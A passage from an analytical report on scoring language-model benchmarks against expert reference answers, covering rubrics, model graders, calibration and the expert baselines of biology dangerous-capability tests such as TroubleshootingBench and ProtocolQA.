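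The rest of the difference probably comes from the questions. The answer to a quiz question is usually a name, which a program can easily find in a long reply. Cutting TriviaQA's lists of accepted answers to the length of those in Natural Questions and marking the same replies again would test this directly.

The human scores also depend on the keys. The judges could see the keys while marking, and they kept and marked by keys that contained factual errors. Valid answers that differed from the key may have lost credit with the judges too, in which case both gaps are too small.

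### Panels that disagree

An any-one-of list treats every reference as equally good. An evaluator can instead compare the response with each expert's answer and average the results. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 18 problems from two student contests in mathematical modelling. A model has four hours per problem, without internet access, and returns a file of numbers. The researchers first built the benchmark around one prize-winning paper per problem, called the anchor. They then collected all 99 available prize-winning papers, of which 94 reported a quantity they could score. The number per problem ranges from 1 to 18, with a median of 4. A model's score on a problem is its average closeness to the papers.

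One problem concerns momentum in tennis, the idea that a player who is winning becomes more likely to win the next points. Ten of the 11 prize-winning papers conclude that the data support momentum, and the eleventh, the anchor, concludes that they do not. A model that agrees with the majority scores 0.909 (10/11), and one that agrees with the anchor scores 0.091 (1/11). If the anchor were the only reference, the second model would score higher than the first. Wu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice between valid statistical tests, so neither score is much evidence of how well a model did the mathematics.

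The researchers say they keep problems like this one out of their headline rankings, but their published 18-problem averages include it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 36.4% on this problem over three runs, the score a model would get by agreeing with the majority in one run and with the anchor in two. GPT-5.5 scored 9.1%. Without the tennis problem, GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 falls from 4.8 points to 3.5.

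Averaging over a panel makes the score depend less on which reference was chosen, but it does not raise a good model's expected score. In the PCR example, a model that answers in the experts' proportions agrees with 38% of the panel on average, whether the panel has one member or a hundred. A model can score 100% only when the whole panel agrees.

Some papers on a panel may also be wrong. Another contest problem is to find how fast the head of a parade dragon made of linked benches can move if no handle may exceed 2 metres per second. The anchor's answer was 1.406 m/s, at which one handle would reach 2.257 m/s, because the students who wrote it had checked only whole seconds and missed a peak between them. Twelve models had given the correct value, 1.246 m/s, and scored 49.82%, while two that matched the faulty anchor scored 100%. Wu and colleagues found the error by checking the anchor against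 the speed limit, and corrected it. Even so, the four models with published per-problem scores all get 83.4% on this one, presumably because other papers on the panel report different values. When an evaluator can test an answer directly, as here, the test is better evidence than the panel's vote.

The script concordance test, used in medical education, weights a panel in another way. The student reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, and rates on a five-point scale how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. A panel of experts rates the same items. The credit for an option is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular option. If five of ten experts choose one option, three another and two a third, these options earn 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

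The next table applies the three scoring rules to the PCR example. The first row uses three randomly drawn references, and the other rows assume a panel large enough to reflect the true proportions.

| Rule | Same proportions as the experts | Always the annealing temperature | Always too little DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match among three references | 73% | 88% | 49% |
| Average over the panel | 38% | 50% | 20% |
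| Script concordance weights | 76% | 100% | 40% |

Script concordance weights give full marks for the answer most popular among experts and partial credit for the others. This makes sense if popularity indicates quality, but if the three causes are equally good, the rule penalises a model for giving a less common one.

*ER-Reason* (2025) builds questions in the format of a script concordance test from emergency-room notes, but it doesn't use these weights. Two physicians rate each step, a third settles their disagreements, and the consensus becomes the single reference answer. *ER-Reason* cites a comparable evaluation in which physicians who scored possible diagnoses from real emergency notes gave exactly the same score 54% of the time. At that rate, a consensus key would leave out one physician's view on nearly half the items.

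### Rubrics

A rubric can give credit for parts of an answer, such as the diagnosis, the explanation and the next step. But if the criteria come from one model solution, a different solution fails them just as it fails to match a single reference. Two rubrics for the PCR question, each with three criteria worth two points, show the difference.

| Criterion | Rubric drawn from the reference | Rubric open to other causes |
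|---|---|---|
| Cause | Names an annealing temperature that was too high | Names a cause that fits the facts given |
| Explanation | States that the primers could not attach | Explains correctly how that cause prevents a product |
| Next step | Recommends a lower temperature | Proposes a step that would confirm or rule out that cause |

Suppose a response blames a degraded enzyme, explains that without it no new strands form, and proposes a control reaction with DNA and primers known to work. It scores 0 out of 6 on the first rubric and 6 on the second. A response that blames the annealing temperature, wrongly claims that the heat destroyed the DNA, and recommends a lower temperature scores 4 on both. The first rubric withholds points for the false explanation, so it measures more than a comparison of final answers would, but it still gives no credit to a response that names any cause other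 than the annealing temperature.

Real rubrics can have this fault, as the unnecessary milestones in *EngTrace* show. In law, Nagl reports that model graders with a reference answer still mark down defensible alternatives, and that no study has tested whether graders with task-specific rubrics do better. Such rubrics improve agreement between model graders and people, but, as in Mao and colleagues' study, the models and the people could both reject the same good alternative.

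The second PCR rubric requires more knowledge from the grader, who must judge whether a cause fits the facts. Writing down the alternatives in advance can help. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 756 questions about laboratory work in organic synthesis and materials science. Each question shows evidence, such as a photograph or an instrument reading, and asks what has happened or what to do next. The question's writer recorded the relevant evidence, acceptable alternative explanations or actions, critical errors, and descriptions of responses that deserve 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Two other experts reviewed each question, and the team revised or dropped those that remained ambiguous.

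To check the marking, two experts re-scored about 20% of one model's responses with the same rubrics. Their average scores in the five subject categories were within 1.4 points of those from the two model graders, so on average the graders applied the rubrics much as experts would. Because the experts used the same lists of alternatives, this check could not test whether the lists were complete.

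*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) combines a rubric with several references. Four to six clinicians independently answered each of its 47 questions on women's health. A model grader receives all the answers to a question, a checklist for that question, and a rubric of 23 criteria that covers accuracy, safety, completeness and other qualities. If matching any one reference were enough, four independent references would credit 81% of good answers in the PCR example, and six would credit more than 90%. But a grader that sees several answers could instead expect a response to include every point that any of the clinicians made. Grading the same responses with one clinician's answer and then with all of them would show which effect is larger.

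An acceptable answer can also fail a long rubric because of what it leaves out. *WHBench* counts a response as correct if it earns at least 80% of the available range of points. The clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for typical model responses. A brief answer that a colleague would accept may leave out follow-up, referral or social circumstances. The best of the 22 models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 72.1%, and 35.5% of its responses counted as correct. An evaluator could find out how much of the shortfall comes from the rubric's length by marking the clinicians' answers by the same criteria, removing each answer from the references while it is marked.

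Rubrics reduce disagreement between markers but do not remove it. Nagl describes a German mock examination in which 15 or 16 people marked each script with a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale that runs to 18. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports that even with a detailed rubric, pairs of clinical experts agreed on only 69% to 78% of their ratings, depending on what they rated. In *WHBench*, two model graders gave the same overall label (correct, partly correct or incorrect) to only 51.6% of responses, with a kappa of 0.24, but they ranked the models very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This agreement supports using such graders to rank models more than it supports using them to decide whether a model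 passes a fixed threshold.

Nagl recommends that a rubric give credit for arguments, describe alternative paths separately, and leave to the examiner any path its writer did not foresee. He also explains that German examination law forbids examiners to penalise the same mistake twice, so they should judge later steps in light of the candidate's earlier decision. A laboratory rubric could use the same rule. If a response blames the wrong part of a reaction but then designs a sound test of that suspicion, it should lose marks for the diagnosis but not for the test.

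The evaluator can also narrow the question until it has one answer. In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,465 questions on classical Islamic scholarship, where recognised scholars legitimately differ. They tied each question to a source work and, for open-ended questions, restricted the expected answers. The jurisprudence questions, for example, cover only the positions in the selected works. This makes marking against one reference much safer but changes what the test measures. A model that can report what a particular manual recommends may still be poor at choosing between recommendations.

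### What more references cost

If a response is scored by its best match among several references, adding references can raise its score but never lower it. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the marking is better, because bad answers may gain credit too. A loose matcher may accept a wrong answer that resembles a new reference, or the new reference may itself be wrong. If experts are wrong on 5% of questions and make their mistakes independently, about 23% of questions with five experts' references will have at least one wrong reference. A wrong reference gives credit to a wrong answer only if the model makes the same mistake, but this can happen when experts and models share outdated knowledge, as eight models did with Epstein's old rule on rheumatic fever.

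If each reference independently lets through 2% of unacceptable answers, the false-positive rate with *k* references is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. The table combines this rate with the PCR example for a model whose answers are actually acceptable 40% of the time.

| References | Sensitivity *s* | False-positive rate *f* | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 73% | 5.9% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 87% | 9.6% | 40.5% |
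| 10 | 97% | 18.3% | 49.8% |

The score is nearly right with five references only because the errors happen to cancel, and with ten it is almost ten points too high. Returns also diminish, since the second reference adds 22 points to sensitivity and the fifth adds about 5, while each takes roughly the same amount of expert time. Before using a longer list, an evaluator should have experts review a random sample of the answers that gain credit under it.

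Some evaluators save time by extending the list with acceptable answers that experts find in models' responses, as Kamalloo and colleagues did. This adds answers that no expert thought of in advance, but it favours the models whose responses the experts reviewed, because a later model may give an acceptable answer that nobody has added. To compare the later model fairly with the earlier ones, the evaluator has to review its rejected answers as well, and then mark all the models again with the same list.

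The expert baseline, which is the experts' own score under the same marking, should use as many references per question as the model's score. Suppose three biologists answer every PCR question. The evaluator marks the model against all three answers but can mark each biologist only against the other two, since everyone matches their own answer. If the model answers exactly as biologists do, it scores 73% and they score 60%, a 13-point lead that comes only from the extra reference. With two biologists per question, the false lead is 22 points.

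The remedy is to leave out one biologist at a time, mark both that person and the model against the remaining two, and average the results. Both then score 60%. Alternatively, the evaluator can recruit people who did not write the references and mark their answers the same way as the models'. *LabOPBench* did this on 100 of its synthesis questions. Five participants with PhD-level training averaged 45.9%, five undergraduates averaged 31.0%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 43.7%. The model therefore appears close to the PhD participants, although five people are too few to establish a difference of 2.2 points in either direction. Without the human scores for comparison, the model's score would look like a clear failure.

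## Language models as graders

A model grader might use its own knowledge to credit a second answer that is as good as the reference, which would fix this flaw in single-reference scoring. It might also reject that answer as a program would, but with a fluent explanation. The outcome depends on what the evaluator gives the grader and whether the grader could have answered the question itself.

### What a grader receives and returns

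A model grader receives the question, the response and instructions. It may also receive one reference answer, with or without a marking scheme. It returns a verdict or a mark on a scale.

Without a reference answer, the grader relies on its own knowledge. In the PCR example, it can credit the degraded-enzyme answer if it has enough knowledge of biology, but it may also credit a wrong answer that sounds right.

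When a grader has only one reference answer, its verdict depends heavily on its instructions, as in the earlier comparison of grading prompts. A grader told to look for a match rejects the enzyme response, while one with looser instructions must use its own knowledge to judge it.

When a grader uses a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points, the enzyme response scores well or badly depending on how the criteria are worded, as with the two PCR rubrics.

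### Graders with a false reference

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured how far graders follow a reference solution by giving them false ones. Three people marked each of GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from British school examinations and university textbooks, and the majority mark served as the standard. Five models then marked the same answers with no solution, with the true solution, and with a false solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the true ones, for example by doubling the main number or flipping a sign.

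The table gives each grader's average error as a percentage of the available marks. The human markers differed from their own majority by 5.1% on average.

| Grader | No solution | True solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2 | 7.0 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 36.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 38.4 |

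The human markers had given 652 answers full marks. When the graders were given a false solution, they took off 29% to 60% of the marks on these answers, compared with roughly 4% to 12% in the other two conditions. The graders did not follow the false solutions completely, since a program that rejected every mismatch would have taken off nearly all the marks.

The instructions may explain part of this. Graders that had a solution were told to compare the response with it and to be strict, although they could credit a clearly correct alternative method. A grader that rejected a correct answer may have been following these instructions, so the experiment does not prove that the graders could not recognize correct physics. Either way, a correct answer loses marks when the benchmark's key is wrong.

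Even the true solutions did not make the grading of fully correct answers more accurate. When Yeadon and colleagues averaged the five graders' marks, the error across all questions fell from 12.7% without a solution to 8.3% with the true one. On the 652 fully correct answers, it was 7.9% without a solution and 8.4% with one. The whole improvement must therefore have come from the other 499 answers, where these figures imply that the error fell from about 19% to 8%. The reference reduced false credit and left sensitivity about the same.

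The cases in which all five graders contradicted the human markers show the same pattern. Without a solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero, and the true solution reduced this to two. The number of fully correct answers that all five graders gave zero rose from nine to 12. An increase of three is too small to show that references make graders harsher, and the stricter instructions could also explain it, but there is no sign that references help graders recognise good answers. The wrongly rejected answers included rough estimates, such as how many books a library could hold, and a length of 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4.

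### Whether the grader could answer the question itself

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared how language models graded answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves and to questions they had got wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models, all now outdated, answered all 200 questions. Annotators judged each of the 1,200 responses three times, and the researchers excluded the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as graders.

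The table shows each grader's agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, when it marked one response at a time.

| Grader | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: expert's reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
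| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the graders agreed with the annotators little better than chance on questions the graders themselves had got wrong. Letting a grader use its own answer as the reference generally didn't help (GPT-4o's kappa on these questions was 0.13). With the expert's reference, even Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest grader, agreed with the annotators more than GPT-4o did without one, both on questions the grader had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong.

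A reference has to be correct to have this effect, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the five graders' overall kappa was 0.69 with the expert's reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, and 0.21 with a reference that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Graders occasionally overruled a wrong reference, but more often they accepted an answer because they mistakenly claimed it agreed with the reference. Unchecked references can be very poor. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 original MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written.

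These results probably overstate how well a reference works on open questions. The annotators saw the expert's reference, so they and the grader could both miss whatever it omitted, as in the mathematics study by Mao and colleagues. The experts wrote their questions to have a single answer, and the excluded 14% probably contained many of the doubtful cases.

The correct answers that single-reference scoring marks wrong are therefore the hardest for a grader to recognize as correct. To credit the degraded-enzyme answer, a grader needs knowledge that the reference does not contain. A current model very likely has that knowledge for a teaching-laboratory PCR. It is less likely to have it for questions that the strongest models still fail, which are the questions benchmark builders prefer.

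### What a marking scheme adds

A marking scheme can supply some of the missing knowledge. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a set of 145 competition problems, most of which require a proof. Three models attempted each problem, and experts marked the 435 solutions from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable. The experts used the schemes as a guide when marking and could give full credit to a valid proof that took another route.

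The table gives the average difference, in points, between six model graders and the experts.

| Grader | Neither document | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
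| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference solution did. A reference solution shows one finished proof, while the scheme also shows how much credit to give an incomplete one. Without either document, o3 overscored weak proofs by 1.7 points on average. Five of the six graders had a slightly larger error with both documents than with the scheme alone, although the margins of error overlap.

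Running o3 five times with both documents and taking the median mark gave the smallest error, 0.926 points, only slightly below the average of 0.981 for single runs. The median was within one point of the experts' mark for 77.7% of solutions. Two experts marking the same solution were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Part of this accuracy comes from the experts and the grader using the same marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new scheme, accuracy fell, whether the scheme came from the same model and prompt as the original or from a different model. If a new scheme is roughly as good as the original, the marks o3 gives with it are about as defensible, even though they agree less well with those of experts who used the original.

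The researchers also compared a flexible instruction, which lets the grader give equal credit for valid alternative steps, with a strict one that penalises departures from the scheme. o3 graded more accurately under the flexible instruction, with an error of 0.96 points compared with 1.10 under the strict one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better under the strict instruction, because the flexible one made them too generous. Evaluators should therefore check that a grader can tell valid alternatives from faulty ones before instructing it to accept alternatives. Even the combined o3 grader sometimes gave a proof credit for following the scheme's structure when the proof's central claim was false.

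### Five ways to apply a rubric

If a rubric helps, a more elaborate way of applying it might help further. For the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods on four sets of expert-marked work, two of them in biology. BioTAQ has 48 open-ended questions on laboratory biology, each with its own list of 1 to 22 criteria. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a commercial supplier, marked from 0 to 6. The methods were:

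- **Single rubric:** the grader receives the whole rubric and returns a score in one step.
- **List of items:** the grader answers yes or no to one criterion at a time, and a program adds up the results.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program fits their weights to artificial answers.
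- **Prompt optimisation:** software called DSPy tries out changes to the instructions and keeps those that reduce the error on artificial answers.

The researchers did not run criteria decomposition on the biology sets. The table gives the average error of the other four methods as a percentage of the scale, first for GPT-4.1 and then averaged over all five graders in the comparison.

| Method | BioTAQ, GPT-4.1 | BioTAQ, five graders | TwistDNA, GPT-4.1 | TwistDNA, five graders |
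|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.0 | 16.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| List of items | 14.4 | 14.6 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Metaprompting | 12.9 | 18.2 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| Prompt optimisation | 12.2 | 21.5 | 18.8 | 19.0 |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, and the TwistDNA results support this. The BioTAQ results are less clear. For GPT-4.1, the four methods differ by less than the margin of error. Marking one item at a time was better for the three weaker graders, and it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. This may be because weaker graders, unlike stronger ones, can't mark a long list reliably in one step. Marking one item at a time also made the choice of grader matter less, with errors between 13.6% and 15.5% for all five.

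After prompt optimisation, four different graders all had an error of exactly 18.8% on TwistDNA, probably because the tuned instructions made them return the same scores whatever the record contained. The researchers suspect that the tuning fitted peculiarities of the artificial answers.

They also had three research assistants with little training in biology mark BioTAQ. The assistants' average error was 18.7%, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4.1 with the single rubric, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for differences between markers. The experts used the same rubrics, so these figures can't show whether the rubrics left out valid approaches.

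### Testing a grader with two valid answers

If some questions have more than one known valid answer, an evaluator can test directly whether a grader rejects good answers. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chronologic* for a benchmark of how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Most of the benchmark's reference answers come from texts of the period.

For 520 of the 866 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's response with a reference answer without being told which is which. It picks the more accurate and relevant one or declares a tie. The response passes if it wins or ties, so it does not have to match the reference. In the PCR example, a competent grader could declare a tie between the enzyme and the annealing temperature.

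The researchers estimated how often this grader rejects a valid answer by having it compare two valid answers to each of 72 questions, in both orders. The correct verdict is a tie, so any preference is an error. In real marking, only half of these errors would make a response lose credit, because a response preferred over the reference still passes. The researchers therefore halved the error rate of about 8.4% and estimated that the grader wrongly rejects 4.2% of valid answers. They estimated how often it wrongly gives credit by having it compare reference answers with answers that people had labelled as wrong. It failed to reject the wrong answer in 2.7% of comparisons.

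These rates correspond to *s* = 0.958 and *f* = 0.027. A model with a true share of 80% would score about 77%, so the distortion is small. But both rates may be too favourable:

- The valid answers in the test were mostly authentic period texts. A model's valid answer is likely to differ from them in style, and the grader might then prefer the reference more than half the time.
- The wrong answers were ones that the benchmark's builders had prepared. Models' own mistakes may be harder to spot.
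- The researchers moved questions with a false-credit rate above 25% to a different scoring method before calculating the 2.7%. That is sensible for the benchmark, but the figure does not describe how the grader would do on the questions they moved.

The same idea improves the earlier check in which two experts answer every question and the evaluator counts the matches. If a third expert first confirms that both answers are acceptable, every mismatch the grader reports is a wrong rejection rather than an expert's mistake.

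### Why correlation with experts is not calibration

Evaluators often defend a grader by reporting how well its scores correlate with experts' scores. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the grader and the experts put all the answers in the same order, and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. A grader is calibrated if its scores are also at the right level, which rank correlation does not measure. For example, a grader that scores every answer 20 points higher than the experts do has a correlation of 1, even though all its scores are too high.

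*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of about this size between a model grader and three experts on two 100-point scales for chemical and biological misuse. The first scale measures how well a model resists attempts to obtain prohibited help, and the second measures how usable its harmful content is when it complies. The experts agreed closely with one another. The grader largely preserved their ranking, with rank correlations of 0.78 on the first scale and 0.63 on the second, but its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher than theirs. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

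Inflated resistance scores make a model look safer than it is, while inflated harm scores make it look more dangerous. Suppose a developer requires a resistance score of at least 70 and the experts would give a model 50. If the grader added its average excess of about 24 points, the model would score about 74 and pass.

Subtracting 23.8 from every score, or using the more careful statistical methods described earlier, would correct the average but leave many individual scores wrong, because the excess varies between items. If it were the same for every item, the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts' would be 1.

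An evaluator who looked only at the rank correlation between the graders' combined marks and the human marks could overlook a completely false answer key. In the physics experiment, this correlation was still 0.77 when every solution was false, compared with 0.85 when the graders had no solution. Poor answers still scored badly, and many good ones kept some of their marks.

A small average error can also make a grader look better than it is. Yeadon and colleagues also had models mark 55 scripts of short physics essays. After the models had seen examples marked by people, their combined marks differed from the mean of five human markers by an average of 3.2 points out of 100. Two human markers differed from each other by 6.8 points on average. Yet the rank correlation was 0.03, so the models' ranking of the scripts had almost no relation to the human ranking. The models had learned roughly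 where marks usually fall. Judging by the published spread of the marks and the human markers' very low agreement, a grader that gave every script the average mark would have had an error of only about 2.3 points.

A grader's average error can also hide errors that differ between models. On ProofBench's seven-point scale, o3 with both documents had an average bias of only −0.01 points, but it marked its own proofs 0.37 points too low and Gemini's 0.31 too high. When Gemini graded, it marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high and o3's 0.09 too low, which gave it an unearned advantage over o3 of about 1.5 points.

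Some uses of a grader only require it to rank answers well. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used the combined grader to choose the best proof for each. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points, while the best available proofs averaged 4.62. A grader that marked every proof one point too high would have made the same choices, but it could not be used to decide whether a model had reached a fixed standard.

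### Deciding whether to admit a grader

In the benchmark MA-Bench, a model may serve as a grader only if it agrees with the expert majority at least as well as the experts agree with one another. This rule accounts for the difficulty of the task by setting a lower threshold when the experts disagree more.

Taken literally, the rule favours the grader, because it compares the grader with the majority of experts, which is more reliable than any one expert. Suppose three experts each judge 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 82% of answers, while the majority is right on 97.2%. A grader whose mistakes are also independent would agree with the majority 82% of the time if it were right on only 84% of answers. It could therefore pass while making 60% more mistakes than an expert. A fairer test holds out one expert at a time and compares both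 that expert and the grader with the remaining experts.

The rule also sets a low bar when experts disagree a lot. The essay graders would pass it on average error, despite being unable to order the scripts. For *Chronologic*'s harder questions, six human readers chose the better of two answers in 90 pairs. They agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with the automatic scoring 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The automatic scoring does about as well as a person there, but neither is reliable on a single pair. (The researchers had deliberately included many close pairs.)

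The same comparison is harder to pass on the school and textbook physics questions, where people agreed well. The best grader with a true solution had an error of 6.5%, against 5.1% for the human markers, so it would narrowly fail. The comparison slightly favours the human markers, because each marker's own vote counted towards the majority.

As in any expert re-rating, the experts in an admission test should judge the answers before they see the reference.

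## Dangerous-capability benchmarks and their thresholds

Many dangerous-capability evaluations in biology test whether a model can troubleshoot a failed experiment from a written description. The questions require practical knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out, and evaluators can base them on harmless laboratory work. But like the PCR question, they often describe a symptom that could have several causes.

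### Keys made by inserting an error

An expert usually writes a troubleshooting question by putting a mistake into a working protocol, and the mistake is the reference answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues built most of LabCompiler this way. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) lists BioLP-bench, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench as other tests that use this method.

BioLP-bench covers 11 laboratory techniques, including PCR. As Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains, the model has to find the mistake in a protocol that would make the experiment fail and ignore changes that would not affect the result. It answers in free text, and a model grader marks the answer. ProtocolQA describes what happened when someone followed a flawed protocol and asks how to correct it. The original questions are multiple choice, but OpenAI has rewritten 108 as short-answer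 questions.

Suppose an expert raises the annealing temperature in a working PCR protocol and reports that the reaction yields no product. This is a better question than one that only describes a failed PCR, because the model can read the other steps and rule out those that look sound. But written protocols are incomplete, and if this one omits how the laboratory stored the enzyme, a degraded enzyme could also explain the result. The original protocol may also have a weak point that its author has learned to work around. A grader that looks for the inserted error gives no credit for either answer. A response that identifies the right step may also give a different remedy from the one in the key.

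OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a safety report on two models whose weights the company published, introduced TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs in fields such as genetics and microbiology wrote out protocols they had used in their own laboratories. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly so that a model could not recall the published version. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each of which introduces a realistic mistake, such as poor homogenisation technique, and describes the failed result. After an independent expert review, the test had 52 protocols and 156 questions.

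Twelve other PhD experts took the test. OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold", and every model it tested scored lower. The 80th percentile of 12 scores falls between the third- and fourth-highest, so the threshold depends heavily on two people, and a different dozen experts could have produced quite a different figure. If 12 experts are chosen at random, there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all of them score below the true 80th percentile for experts in general.

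### Hard questions or a narrow key?

About four fifths of these experts scored below 36.4% on questions written by other biologists. The scores alone fit two explanations. The questions may be hard, since OpenAI designed them around tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. An expert on proteins may also know little about growing viruses. The answer key may also be too narrow, in which case the experts lost marks for naming other causes that explain the failed experiment equally well.

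OpenAI's results on its other troubleshooting tests give some clues.

| Test | Answer format | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | multiple choice | average 40% | all above 40% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | multiple choice | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | all above 63%, none above 80% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, 108 questions | short answer | median 42%, consensus 54% | all below 42% |
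| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | short answer | 80th percentile 36.4% | all below 36.4% |

The models beat the average on the first multiple-choice test and most experts on the second, but fell short on both short-answer tests. Models may be better at picking out a good answer than producing one, or they may use clues in the options. Short-answer marking may also reject more of the models' good answers than of the experts'. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the table is not enough to identify the cause.

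The consensus score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended is more suggestive. OpenAI describes the inserted errors as egregious and the protocols as common published ones. All 19 experts had a PhD and more than a year of laboratory experience. If the consensus is the answer that most of them gave, they collectively disagreed with the key on 46% of the questions. A group of trained biologists seems unlikely to miss so many glaring errors in familiar procedures. Some of the shortfall may come from questions on which they reached no consensus, but that would also suggest that the questions allow several answers.

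An expert re-rating would separate the two explanations. Other experts would receive the protocol, the failed result and a sample of the test-takers' answers, without the key, and judge whether each answer is acceptable. Suppose 57 of one expert's 156 answers (36.5%) were marked correct against the key and 99 were marked wrong. If the raters confirm the 57 and accept only five of the other answers, the expert's true score is 40%, and the questions are hard. If they accept 40 of the others, the true score is 62% and the key's sensitivity is only 0.59. The raters should judge models' answers in the same session, because the key may be more or less accurate for them. OpenAI reports an expert review of the questions but no such re-rating of the answers.

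### Low scores in virology

Experts do even worse on the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Unfamiliarity with the field therefore can't explain the low score.

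The format may explain much of it. The test exists in several versions, and the experts took the one SecureBio recommends, in which the test-taker must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. If a question has five statements and an expert has an independent 75% chance of judging each one correctly, the expert gets the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). An expert can lose the whole mark over a single statement on which specialists reasonably differ, and Ho and Berg note that the questions are so specialised that they reach the limits of expert consensus.

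This version was also harder for models than ordinary multiple choice or open-ended answers. The best model in June 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. Anthropic described the test as saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, because 43.8% is far from a perfect score and faulty questions are unlikely to explain the gap. A test is saturated only when it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones, and models can outscore experts before that happens.

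Two tests of a similar skill can also give the same models very different scores. Igor Ivanov, who created BioLP-bench, pointed out that GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now long out of date, scored 53% and 48% on ProtocolQA but 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-bench. ProtocolQA is multiple choice, so guessing earns some marks. That could explain part of the gap, but so could differences in the questions or in how well the BioLP-bench grader recognised each model's good answers.

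### What an expert baseline corrects

Suppose the marking on TroubleshootingBench credits 70% of acceptable answers and no unacceptable ones (*s* = 0.7, *f* = 0). A model that answers 50% of the questions acceptably would score 35%, just below the 36.4% threshold. An evaluator who took 36.4% as a strong expert's true ability would conclude that the model is less able than the expert, even though the model's true ability is 50%.

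But the threshold is itself a score from the same marking. If the experts also lost 30% of their acceptable answers, the expert who scored 36.4% had a true share of 52%. The model's 50% really is slightly lower, and the evaluator's conclusion is correct. As in a comparison of two models, equal error rates shrink the gap without changing the order. (Here the measured gap is 1.4 points, or about two questions out of 156, so chance could easily reverse it.)

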